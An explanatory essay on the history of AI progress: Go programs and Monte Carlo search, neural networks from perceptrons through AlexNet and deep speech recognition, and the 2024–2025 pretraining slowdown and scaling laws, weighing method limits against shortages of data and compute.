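A 2004 test gives a rough measure of how much extra computing helped in Go. The program SlugGo looked 16 moves ahead, using an existing program, GNU Go, to suggest moves for both sides. In the online discussion *SlugGo v.s. Many Faces* (2004), a GNU Go developer estimated the improvement at two stones for 18 times the thinking time. Doshay, who ran the project, replied that eight processors had worked in parallel, so the computing was up to 144 times as much, and that he suspected the gain was more than two stones. Another developer, Farnebäck, studied the games and found that SlugGo looked after its weak groups better but, despite the extra search, kept some of the glaring weaknesses of GNU Go, whose judgement it relied on.

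A forecaster could have used those figures to predict when a program would make up the 11 stones that the Ing trainees could give. A factor of 144 is about 7.2 doublings, so 11 stones would take 39 doublings, or 79 years if computers doubled in speed every two years. If SlugGo's real gain was three stones, the wait would be 53 years. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, which may not have been far wrong for programs of that kind.

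Go enthusiasts were more hopeful. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* reports that the researcher John Tromp, a strong amateur player, thought their predictions in 1997 were too optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet in 2010, 4–0, but lost a rematch to a different program, Zen, in early 2012.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A new method, Monte Carlo tree search, arrived in 2006 and removed the need for a hand-written evaluation. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with partly random moves, and counts the wins. In detail, it repeats four steps:

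1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves through the tree of positions it has already examined.
2. When it leaves the tree, it plays quick, semi-random moves until the game ends.
3. It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

The program has to balance trying moves that have done well against trying moves it knows little about. A version by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári gives each move the score

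wins / tries + C × √(ln(total tries) / tries)

where C is a constant that the programmer tunes. Suppose a program has tried one move ten times and won six, and another twice and won once. With C set to 1, the scores are 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10 and 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61. The program tries the second move next, because two games say little about it. Given enough simulations, and a large enough C, this procedure eventually finds the best move. So the more computing it has, the better its evaluations become.

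The effect on the slope was large. Grace reports tests in which each doubling of computing added around 100 Elo points to a Monte Carlo program, although the gain fell as programs got stronger. At that rate, ten times more computing would add about 330 points, similar to Belle's gain in chess. Before 2006 the strongest programs ranked about 6 kyu on a popular Go server, a mid-level amateur rank. By the time of Gelly and colleagues' article, Zen had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher and in the top 5 per cent of players there.

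Thompson and colleagues' line through Go programs since 1990 obscures this change because it combines programs that use different methods. The line rises 246 points for ten times more computing, almost the same as in chess, which would wrongly suggest that the two games had always responded alike to hardware. Computing accounts for only 49 per cent of the variation in strength in Go, which is a warning that the line may be misleading. Tests of a single program show more directly how much its method gains from extra computing.

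Progress after the first jump was steady. The matches in this table come from Gelly and colleagues and the British Go Association.

| Year | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 |
| 2013 | Zen | a top professional | 3 |

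The handicap fell by 1.2 stones a year, a rate that would have brought it to zero around the end of 2015. The opponents varied, though, and it isn't clear how seriously they took these games. In October 2015 Zen lost 3–1 without a handicap to Franz-Josef Dickhut, a leading German amateur, so Monte Carlo search alone was behind that trend.

Adding processors also helped less than the slope implied. A Monte Carlo program uses the result of each simulation to choose the next. Gelly and colleagues explain that simulations running at the same time can't use each other's results, so a thousand at once help less than a thousand in a row.

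### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

In the same month as Zen's defeat, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by developers. A policy network suggested moves worth examining, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, a task nobody had managed to program by hand.

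AlphaGo gained far more strength from its new method than from extra machines. DeepMind tested a version on a single computer, and it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. That is a gap of about 1,000 Elo points, although one loss is too few to measure it precisely. A version running on many computers, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, won 77 per cent of its games against the single-computer version, a gap of about 210 points.

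In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. That was much more than the task required. The next year a new version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0. Okun (2017), reporting from the match, wrote that it needed a tenth of the computation of the 2016 version and ran on one machine.

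### The new method needed computing too

The classical Go programs of 1997 were close to a method limit, but nobody could have run AlphaGo then. DeepMind spent four weeks training its first policy network on 50 graphics chips, using 30 million positions from games between strong players. If computer speed doubled every two years, computers became 512 times faster between 1997 and 2015. The same training on 50 chips from 1997 would therefore have taken about 39 years, and AlphaGo still needed a value network after that. Neural networks also lose more strength than classical programs on slow machines. Hippke found that a neural chess engine needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on the equivalent of a 1990s computer.

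Monte Carlo methods had a milder version of the same problem. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) had already described a program that used no knowledge of Go beyond the rules and chose moves by playing random games. It reached about 25 kyu, a beginner's rank, on a small 9 by 9 board. Brügmann lacked the tree search of 2006 and worked with computers about 90 times slower, a difference of six and a half doublings. At 100 points or more per doubling, the 2006 method would have been at least 650 points weaker on 1993 computers, which would have hidden much of its advantage from anyone who tried it then.

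## Neural networks before 2012: weak method, or too little data and computing?

Most AI researchers gave up on neural networks, the family of methods used in AlphaGo, around 1970 and again in the 1990s, and both times many concluded that the method did not work. Researchers have since rerun parts of this history, changing one factor at a time, which makes it possible to estimate how much of each stall came from the method and how much from a shortage of data or computing.

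### What *Perceptrons* proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1957. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns from examples by adjusting the weights slightly after each wrong answer. Rosenblatt and his colleagues showed that if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, this rule will find such a set in a finite number of steps.

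In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied tasks for which no suitable weights exist. The standard example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w1 and w2 and the threshold t.

| First input | Second input | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w1 > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w2 > t |
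| 1 | 1 | 0 | w1 + w2 ≤ t |

Adding w1 > t and w2 > t gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 > t, which contradicts the last row. No amount of data or computing can help, so this is strictly a limit of the method.

A network with one more layer solves the problem. One unit in the hidden (middle) layer outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. The final unit subtracts the second output from the first, which gives 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

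The perceptrons in Minsky and Papert's book had a first layer of fixed detectors, each looking at part of a picture, and one output unit with adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine cannot tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even, which is XOR extended to many inputs, unless at least one detector looks at every dot. To judge whether a figure is in one piece, the detectors have to look at more and more dots as the picture grows. These theorems ended the hope of doing such tasks with small, local detectors and a single layer of learning.

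Many readers concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end, which the theorems do not support. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. Minsky and Papert were pessimistic about these networks too, but this was only their opinion. In a 1971 report to their funders, they admitted that almost nothing was known about what machines with hidden layers could compute, and said they believed such machines could "do little more than" a simple perceptron.

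The real obstacle was training hidden units. Rosenblatt's rule requires the right answer for the unit being trained, and the examples include that only for the output unit. Minsky and Papert later said that this problem, rather than their book, had caused the decline of perceptron research in the 1970s. Funding also moved to programs built on symbols and rules, so fewer people were looking for a solution.

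### Backpropagation and the second decline

The solution was backpropagation. The computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then works backwards, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next example. Hidden units need to respond smoothly, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope. Paul Werbos described the method in 1974, but it became widely known only after David Rumelhart and his colleagues published it in 1986. They said that pessimism about learning in many-layered machines had been misplaced.

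Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* describes a 1989 article that credited the revival of neural networks to two inputs, cheap memory and faster computers, and to better learning rules, a change in method. But in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969. They predicted that networks trained with these rules would fail at larger scales because they would learn too slowly, settle on poor solutions or need enormous weights.

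Deep networks were hard to train. Many networks used the logistic function, whose slope is at most 0.25. If the weights are around 1, the error signal along any one path shrinks at least fourfold at each layer it passes on its way back. After five layers, at most about a thousandth of it is left, so the early layers hardly learn. Researchers who tried deep networks in the 1990s often found them no better than shallow ones.

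Interest in neural networks faded again. Support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin, worked well on the modest datasets of the time. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that networks with one hidden layer did not beat the standard statistical models in speech recognition by enough to displace them, and that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms could train deeper networks on large amounts of data.

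### An old method on a graphics card

MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, was the standard test for programs that read digits. The lowest error rate was 0.40 per cent in 2003 and 0.39 per cent in 2006. Both records came from designs more complicated than a plain network, and researchers were adding complications every year.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether plain deep networks really fail or "just need more training time." They trained five of them by ordinary backpropagation, without any special architecture or preliminary training. Before each pass through the data, their program slightly rotated, stretched and warped every digit, partly to imitate a shaking hand, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. They used a desktop computer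 whose graphics card ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than the main processor.

| Hidden layers | Weights, millions | Training time, hours | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 23 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 44 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 | 67 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 115 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 | 108 | 0.44% |

In the first four rows, the method stays the same while the networks and the computing grow, and the error rate falls each time. The last network has the most layers, but they are narrower, and it did worse than the five-layer network, so depth alone did not cause the lower error rates.

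The record is weak evidence, because the best network made 35 mistakes and the previous record-holder 39, a difference that could easily be chance. MNIST also left little room to measure further improvement, since many of the 35 digits were ambiguous and the network's second guess was correct for 30 of them. The comparison with an earlier plain network is more informative. In 2003 Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft, who had introduced the warping technique, used it to train a network with a single hidden layer of 800 units and got an error rate of 0.70 per cent. Bigger, deeper networks trained for longer halved that rate.

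The computing time required explains why nobody had seen this before. The best run would have taken about six months on the computer's main processor, which ran at a fortieth of the speed. According to the paper, processors of the late 1990s were at least twenty times slower still, so the same run would have taken about ten years. The researchers who first tested plain networks on MNIST seem to have used the largest ones they could train, and their results were little evidence of how larger ones would perform.

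A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced the error rate to 0.31 per cent by combining several networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

### LeCun's digit reader, rebuilt after 33 years

Early neural networks lacked more than computing power. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network by backpropagation to read digits from American postal codes. It was a convolutional network, which needs few weights because it applies the same small detectors across the whole image. This one had 9,760. It trained on 7,291 images for three days on a workstation and misread 102 of 2,007 test digits.

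In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network. The original images appear to be lost, so he used MNIST digits shrunk to the same size. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and made 82 mistakes. He then added modern techniques one after another while keeping the network and the number of images the same, and separately tried about seven times as many images.

| Version | Mistakes out of 2,007 |
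|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 87 |
| With a modern way of adjusting the weights as well | 72 |
| With images shifted by up to one pixel as well | 43 |
| With dropout and a simpler response curve as well | 32 |
| Rebuilt 1989 network, 50,000 images | 54 |
| All the techniques, 50,000 images | 24 |

Dropout switches off some units at random during training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

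The techniques alone removed 61 per cent of the mistakes, the extra data alone 34 per cent, and the two together 71 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of mistakes counts the same, the techniques account for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total gain, depending on which change comes first. However, the largest single improvement, from 72 mistakes to 43, came from shifting the images, which works by imitating a larger dataset. If shifting counts as data, the share of the other techniques falls to about a third.

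Both halves of the experiment also used more computing than the original. Karpathy estimates that the version with 32 mistakes would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of three. He trained on the larger dataset for 100 passes, or 5 million image presentations, against about 168,000 in the original. At the original speed, this would have taken the workstation three months, so the test of more data was partly a test of more computing.

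LeCun's group could have done a 12-day run, so in that sense they lacked only the ideas. But Karpathy knew in advance which techniques worked. In 1989, every idea that failed would have taken days of machine time, while he could test one in minutes. A shortage of experiment compute, the computing used to try out ideas, can hold back a method unnoticed, because nobody records the ideas they had no time to try.

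After these changes, Karpathy found few further gains for a network of that size. A miniature Transformer did worse than the convolutional network, and many later inventions matter only for much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

### AlexNet

ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, supplied the data. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network now known as AlexNet on 1.2 million ImageNet images in 1,000 categories. The correct category was not among AlexNet's five best guesses for 17.0 per cent of test images. The best earlier method had a rate of 25.7 per cent on this measure, called the top-5 error rate. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a combination of several such networks had a top-5 error rate of 15.3 per cent, and the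 runner-up had 26.2 per cent.

AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many weights as LeCun's network and learned from about 165 times as many images, which were also larger and in colour. Its training took five to six days on two graphics cards, not much longer than the three days LeCun's network had needed 23 years earlier, but the newer hardware could do far more arithmetic in that time.

The design otherwise built on LeCun's, with several additions. Its hidden units passed positive totals on unchanged and turned negative ones into zero. The slope for positive totals is 1 instead of 0.25 or less, so the error signal shrinks less on its way back. In a smaller test, such a network learned about six times faster than one with the older curve. Dropout and altered copies of the images kept the 60 million weights from simply memorising the training set.

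Two comparisons in the same work show what inputs added. A version with half as many detectors in each convolutional layer, which fitted on one graphics card, had a top-5 error rate 1.2 percentage points higher. In the 2012 contest, a single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, and one first trained on 15 million ImageNet pictures in 22,000 categories had 16.6 per cent. The second network also had an extra layer, so the gain isn't purely from data. Neither gain comes close to the gap of more than eight points between AlexNet and earlier methods, but these were small increases in inputs from an already large base. Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected that faster cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results, and later work on images and language confirmed this.

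The new techniques and the extra inputs depended on each other. Without dropout and altered images, a network of that size would have memorized the training images. The same network would not have finished training on LeCun's workstation.

### Speech recognition: a stall that more data did not fix

Speech researchers had been collecting more data for years. Until about 2010, their standard system combined two statistical models. A hidden Markov model represents speech as a sequence of states, roughly the parts of each sound. A Gaussian mixture model estimates how well a short slice of audio fits each state by adding many bell-shaped curves.

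Progress in speech recognition is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, trace this rate on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. It fell from 43 per cent in 1995 to 19.3 per cent in 2000, or by about 15 per cent a year, and then to 15.2 per cent in 2004, or by about 6 per cent a year. The figures come from different evaluations and are not strictly comparable, but improvement clearly slowed, and the next landmark they list is the arrival of deep networks.

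By 2010 some commentators had written off speech recognition. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* reports that accuracy had topped out at 80 per cent in 2001 and that adding data or computing power "made no difference". kmaclean (2010), in *Speech Recognition in the News*, quotes the writer Robert Fortner as saying that the approach of the previous two decades "has hit a dead end". Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* replied that this was like calling aeronautical engineering dead because airliners could not exceed 1,000 miles an hour. That reply defends the products' usefulness but doesn't explain why they had stopped improving.

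Better evidence had existed since 2003. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used experiments in which another team had trained the same kind of system on different amounts of broadcast news. With 6 hours of recordings it got 25.7 per cent of words wrong, and with 108 hours 19.9 per cent. In between, the points lay close to a straight line against the logarithm of the hours, with a fall of about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling:

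error rate = 19.9 − 1.4 × (number of doublings beyond 108 hours)

So more data helped, but only a little. Moore estimated that a ten-year-old child has heard about 10,000 hours of speech. That is about 6.5 doublings beyond 108 hours, and on this line the error rate would still be near 11 per cent. Extrapolating to an error rate near zero, he arrived at between 600,000 and 10 million hours, or 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. He concluded that the field needed a change of approach that would alter the slope of the line. He had correctly diagnosed a limit of the method from published results, eight years before the change came.

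Moore's line did not show what was wrong with the method, but Hinton and colleagues give a reason. Covering points that lie close to the surface of a sphere takes a very large number of bell-shaped curves, although the right formula describes them easily. They argue that speech is similar, because a few movements of the mouth and throat produce it. Saon and colleagues, whose neural networks used 32,000 states, add that the older systems stopped improving beyond about 10,000. They suspect this was because each state in those systems needed its own data, while a neural network shares most of what it learns across all the states.

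Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the mixture model with a network of seven hidden layers and kept the hidden Markov model. Hinton and colleagues report that both systems trained on the same 309 hours of telephone calls. The word error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent, a third fewer errors. If extra data reduced errors at the same rate for telephone calls as for news broadcasts, which is uncertain, the old method would have needed about 80 times as many recordings to improve that much. The network also matched a combination of several elaborate older systems trained on nearly seven times the data.

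Pretraining each layer, then a new technique that many researchers considered essential, contributed less than one percentage point. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* points out that the new systems could keep decades of earlier speech technology, since the network replaced only one part. Replacing a single component in a working system is an unusually clean test, and it indicated that the mixture model was at fault.

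Data became more valuable with the new method. Microsoft researchers working on voice search doubled their labelled recordings from 24 to 48 hours, and the share of sentences their network got entirely right rose from 69.6 to 71.7 per cent. In 2015 Saon and colleagues used about 2,000 hours and larger networks to reach a word error rate of 8.0 per cent on Switchboard. They expected computers to match people within a decade, most likely with several orders of magnitude more data.

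Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reached human parity the following year with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, which they credited mainly to better networks and ways of combining them. Part of the surprise came from a change in the estimated human error rate. The IBM team had taken it to be 4 per cent, but the Microsoft team measured 5.9 per cent for professional transcribers on the same test.

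### How much was method, and who could have found out sooner

Neural network research stalled in the 1970s almost entirely because its methods were limited. A network with nine adjustable numbers can solve XOR, and any computer of the time could have trained it. Researchers lacked a training rule for hidden units, and for most of the decade they lacked it only because few of them knew of Werbos's work. If they had adopted his rule in 1974, they would probably have run short of computing soon afterwards.

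In image recognition, the stall of the 1990s and 2000s came mostly from a shortage of data and computing. Cireşan and colleagues needed a training rule from the 1980s, a 2003 technique for warping images, and a graphics card. In Karpathy's experiment, new techniques accounted for between a third and three-quarters of the improvement, but his own results showed that the network was too small. AlexNet needed both new techniques and more data and computing.

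Speech researchers had enough recordings, since the same 309 hours gave far better results with a different model. A shortage of computing is harder to rule out, because researchers had tried neural networks on speech two decades earlier and could not train deep ones. The old method had reached its limit, and the shortage of computing had kept researchers from seeing that deep networks could replace it.

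| Experiment | What delayed it | Who could have run it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Training a network on XOR (1986) | A training rule that few people knew | Werbos, from 1974 |
| Modern techniques on LeCun's digits (2022) | Ideas, and machine time to test them | LeCun's group in 1989, if they had known what to try |
| Large plain networks on MNIST (2010) | Computing, programming tools and low expectations | Simard's group at Microsoft, at a smaller scale, from about 2005 |
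| AlexNet (2012) | ImageNet, graphics cards and new techniques | Entrants to the ImageNet contest, from 2010 |
| Deep networks on Switchboard (2011) | Computing and low expectations | Speech groups at IBM, Cambridge or Microsoft, probably from about 2007 |

When graphics cards became practical for training neural networks depended on programming tools as well as speed. At first, anyone who wanted to train a network on one had to rewrite the calculation as drawing operations. In 2007 the chip-maker Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language for its cards. LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced progress in neural networks. As with Wilkinson's boring machine, the missing tool came from another industry, in this case video games.

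Simard's group had most of the ingredients first. They published the warping technique in 2003, and in 2005 Simard and Dave Steinkraus were among the first to train a small neural network on a graphics card, although the gain in speed was modest. Even without a card, Cireşan's smallest network would have taken about 39 days to train on a 2008 desktop processor. Its error rate of 0.49 per cent would not have broken the record, but was well below the 0.70 per cent of Simard's plain network, and a second run with a larger network would have shown that the error kept falling with size.

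## The pretraining slowdown of 2024 and 2025

AlexNet's designers hoped that larger networks and datasets would bring better results. By 2020 researchers had formulas that predicted the improvement, and AI companies went on to bet hundreds of millions of dollars on them. In November 2024 journalists reported that the largest new language models had disappointed the companies building them. Outsiders argued about the cause with little evidence. Two years later OpenAI and Anthropic published some of the measurements they had kept secret, so we can now check much of what people said at the time.

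### What scaling laws predict

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score it, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". They show the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, or log-perplexity:

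loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

A probability of 25 per cent gives a loss of 1.39 and 50 per cent gives 0.69, so a lower loss means better prediction.

According to Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that more data and computing reduced errors predictably in systems for images, speech and text alike. In 2020 OpenAI researchers measured the pattern for language models and called it scaling laws. They found that loss falls as a small power of training compute, C:

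loss = constant × C^−0.05

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase cuts 11 per cent of what remains. Under this formula the loss never stops falling, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The formula is a simplification: some loss will always remain, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Data has to grow along with compute. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, gives the rule from the 2022 Chinchilla paper that when compute quadruples, the best model is twice as large and trains on twice as much text. Researchers had tested these patterns on models of up to 16 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and no theory guaranteed that they would hold for larger models.

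The scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, but users care about other things. OpenAI's measurements, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The models therefore typically gave the right token a probability of 37 and 40 per cent, respectively. GPT-4 was far more capable despite this small difference. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict, so a small change in it can hide a large change on the few that decide whether an answer is right. It can equally come from tokens that don't matter for the task. The loss also doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining.

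### From Orion to Mythos Preview

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthened whatever led it to correct answers on practice problems. Booth reports that staff called o1-preview "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that the underlying model was no larger than GPT-4o.

In November 2024 The Information reported doubts inside OpenAI about Orion, the company's next large pretrained model. Anonymous employees said Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg described similar trouble at other companies. Google staff were disappointed with the next Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

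OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Many users found it underwhelming, and within months the company said it would stop offering the model to software developers. GPT-5 followed in August. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT had taken roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

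Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was the largest his team had seen and credited it to better pretraining and post-training. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and larger gains followed at Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5, acknowledging in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that they would help competitors. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The next table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as given in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report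 on the two disclosures by the Chinese outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

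Pretraining stalled, at least in the models that companies released. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by only 0.034 in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Overall capability kept improving because developers found improvements outside pretraining.

### Had the method hit a wall?

Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He told Booth in November 2024 that the companies "had these things they thought were mathematical laws", and that their systems were now falling short of the predictions. He said he hadn't known when it would happen, but "now it seems like we are stuck".

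Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said there are limits to what anyone can learn from text, and compared the problem to the way people misread text messages more often than speech. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum post, argues that people who had come to expect rapid progress because pretraining kept beating forecasts should lower their expectations now that it had disappointed. This is fair, since anyone who counted the earlier successes as evidence for rapid progress should count the disappointment as evidence against it.

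Marcus can make a better argument from OpenAI's figures than he had in 2024. If GPT-4.5 took about ten times the compute of GPT-4, as outsiders estimate, the 2020 formula implies a loss 11 per cent lower, and the actual fall was 3.7 per cent. But OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code, whereas the exponent in the formula came from web text. A model trained on more code would do better on that sample at any size, and Raschka mentions that laboratories are still adjusting the share of code in their training data.

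The index scores point the other way. The elasticity that Whitfill and colleagues measured, 0.454, gives a rough forecast of what tenfold compute should buy:

3.3 doublings of compute × 0.454 = 1.5 doublings of time horizon

At about five index points per doubling, that increase would add 7 or 8 points. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. Some of this gain will have come from better algorithms. OpenAI has published neither model's compute, and the conversion between scales is approximate. Still, the gain is no smaller than earlier scaling would suggest. GPT-4.5 looked poor largely because o1 had scored more than five points higher two months earlier, without a better pretrained model.

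The leaks about Orion contained a similar clue. If the model matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, the rest of the run was a fourfold increase in compute, or two doublings. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, so employees who expected the same leap expected it from less than a third as many doublings. The comparison is loose, because a partly trained large model isn't equivalent to a fully trained small one, but anyone could have made it in November 2024. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, gathered from people at OpenAI and Anthropic that their hopes had been extremely high, and that some had expected a model that could write a PhD thesis.

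Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that sceptics had announced an obstacle at every stage of scaling, and that he had seen this often enough to expect scaling would probably continue, though it "could stop at any time". The rapid fall in loss during 2026 supports his view over the claim that pretraining had reached its limit. The particular recipe used in 2024 may still have reached its limit, since laboratories may have needed a different one to make further progress.

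### Running out of text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and the field was back in an age of discovery. In a December 2024 talk, he called data the fossil fuel of AI. He argued that chips, algorithms and clusters keep improving but there is only one internet, so pretraining as the field knew it would end.

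Epoch AI had quantified this argument earlier in 2024. It estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training datasets kept growing at the same pace.

Those numbers make it unlikely that developers had run out of text in 2024. The largest Llama 3.1 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the stock. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows with the square root of compute, so twenty times the text would support

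20² = 400 times the compute

Training Llama took about 4 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying that by 400 gives 1.6 × 10^28, roughly fifty times the estimates for GPT-4.5. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the text would support a run about six times as large as GPT-4.5's.

High-quality text may have run short much sooner. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 2024 that in reasoning and mathematics "we just don't have that much high quality data". A lab trains on its best sources first, so the text it adds later contributes less.

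Developers also tried synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. OpenAI's staff said that pretraining Orion on it had made the model too much like its predecessors. This is unsurprising because a model that imitates another model's writing mostly learns that model's existing knowledge and mistakes. Voss (2026), in *AI Scaling Laws Slow as OpenAI Inference Hits $2.3B*, repeats a common warning that too much synthetic data can cause "model collapse", a gradual build-up of bias and error.

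Reinforcement learning avoids this problem when a program can check the answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem and the checker picks out the ones that work, which adds information that neither the model nor its training text contained. Mathematics and programming suit this method well, and o1 and its successors improved most in these subjects. According to Erdil, they were also among the subjects where good human data was scarcest.

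Sutskever was therefore partly right. The supply of high-quality text was probably a constraint, and it encouraged laboratories to change methods. But the forecast that pretraining would soon end has not held up so far. In August 2026, Voss still wrote that public text could run out by 2028, but OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster that year than at any time since 2022.

### Too few chips

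Sevilla offered a different explanation in November 2024. He said a model with a hundred times the compute of GPT-4 would need up to a million graphics chips, and nobody had a cluster anywhere near that size. Elon Musk's new supercomputer in Memphis, the largest of its kind, had 100,000. GPT-4 had also arrived 33 months after GPT-3, so the twenty months since GPT-4 were weak evidence of a slowdown.

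Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, worked through the constraint for Transformer. Leaked figures suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a hundredfold increase needs

25,000 × 100 / 3 = about 830,000 chips

for the same length of time. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to answer users' questions and run experiments. A somewhat smaller run of 10^27 operations would still have taken at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, and he thought that tying up half the company's supply for three months would be "pretty irresponsible".

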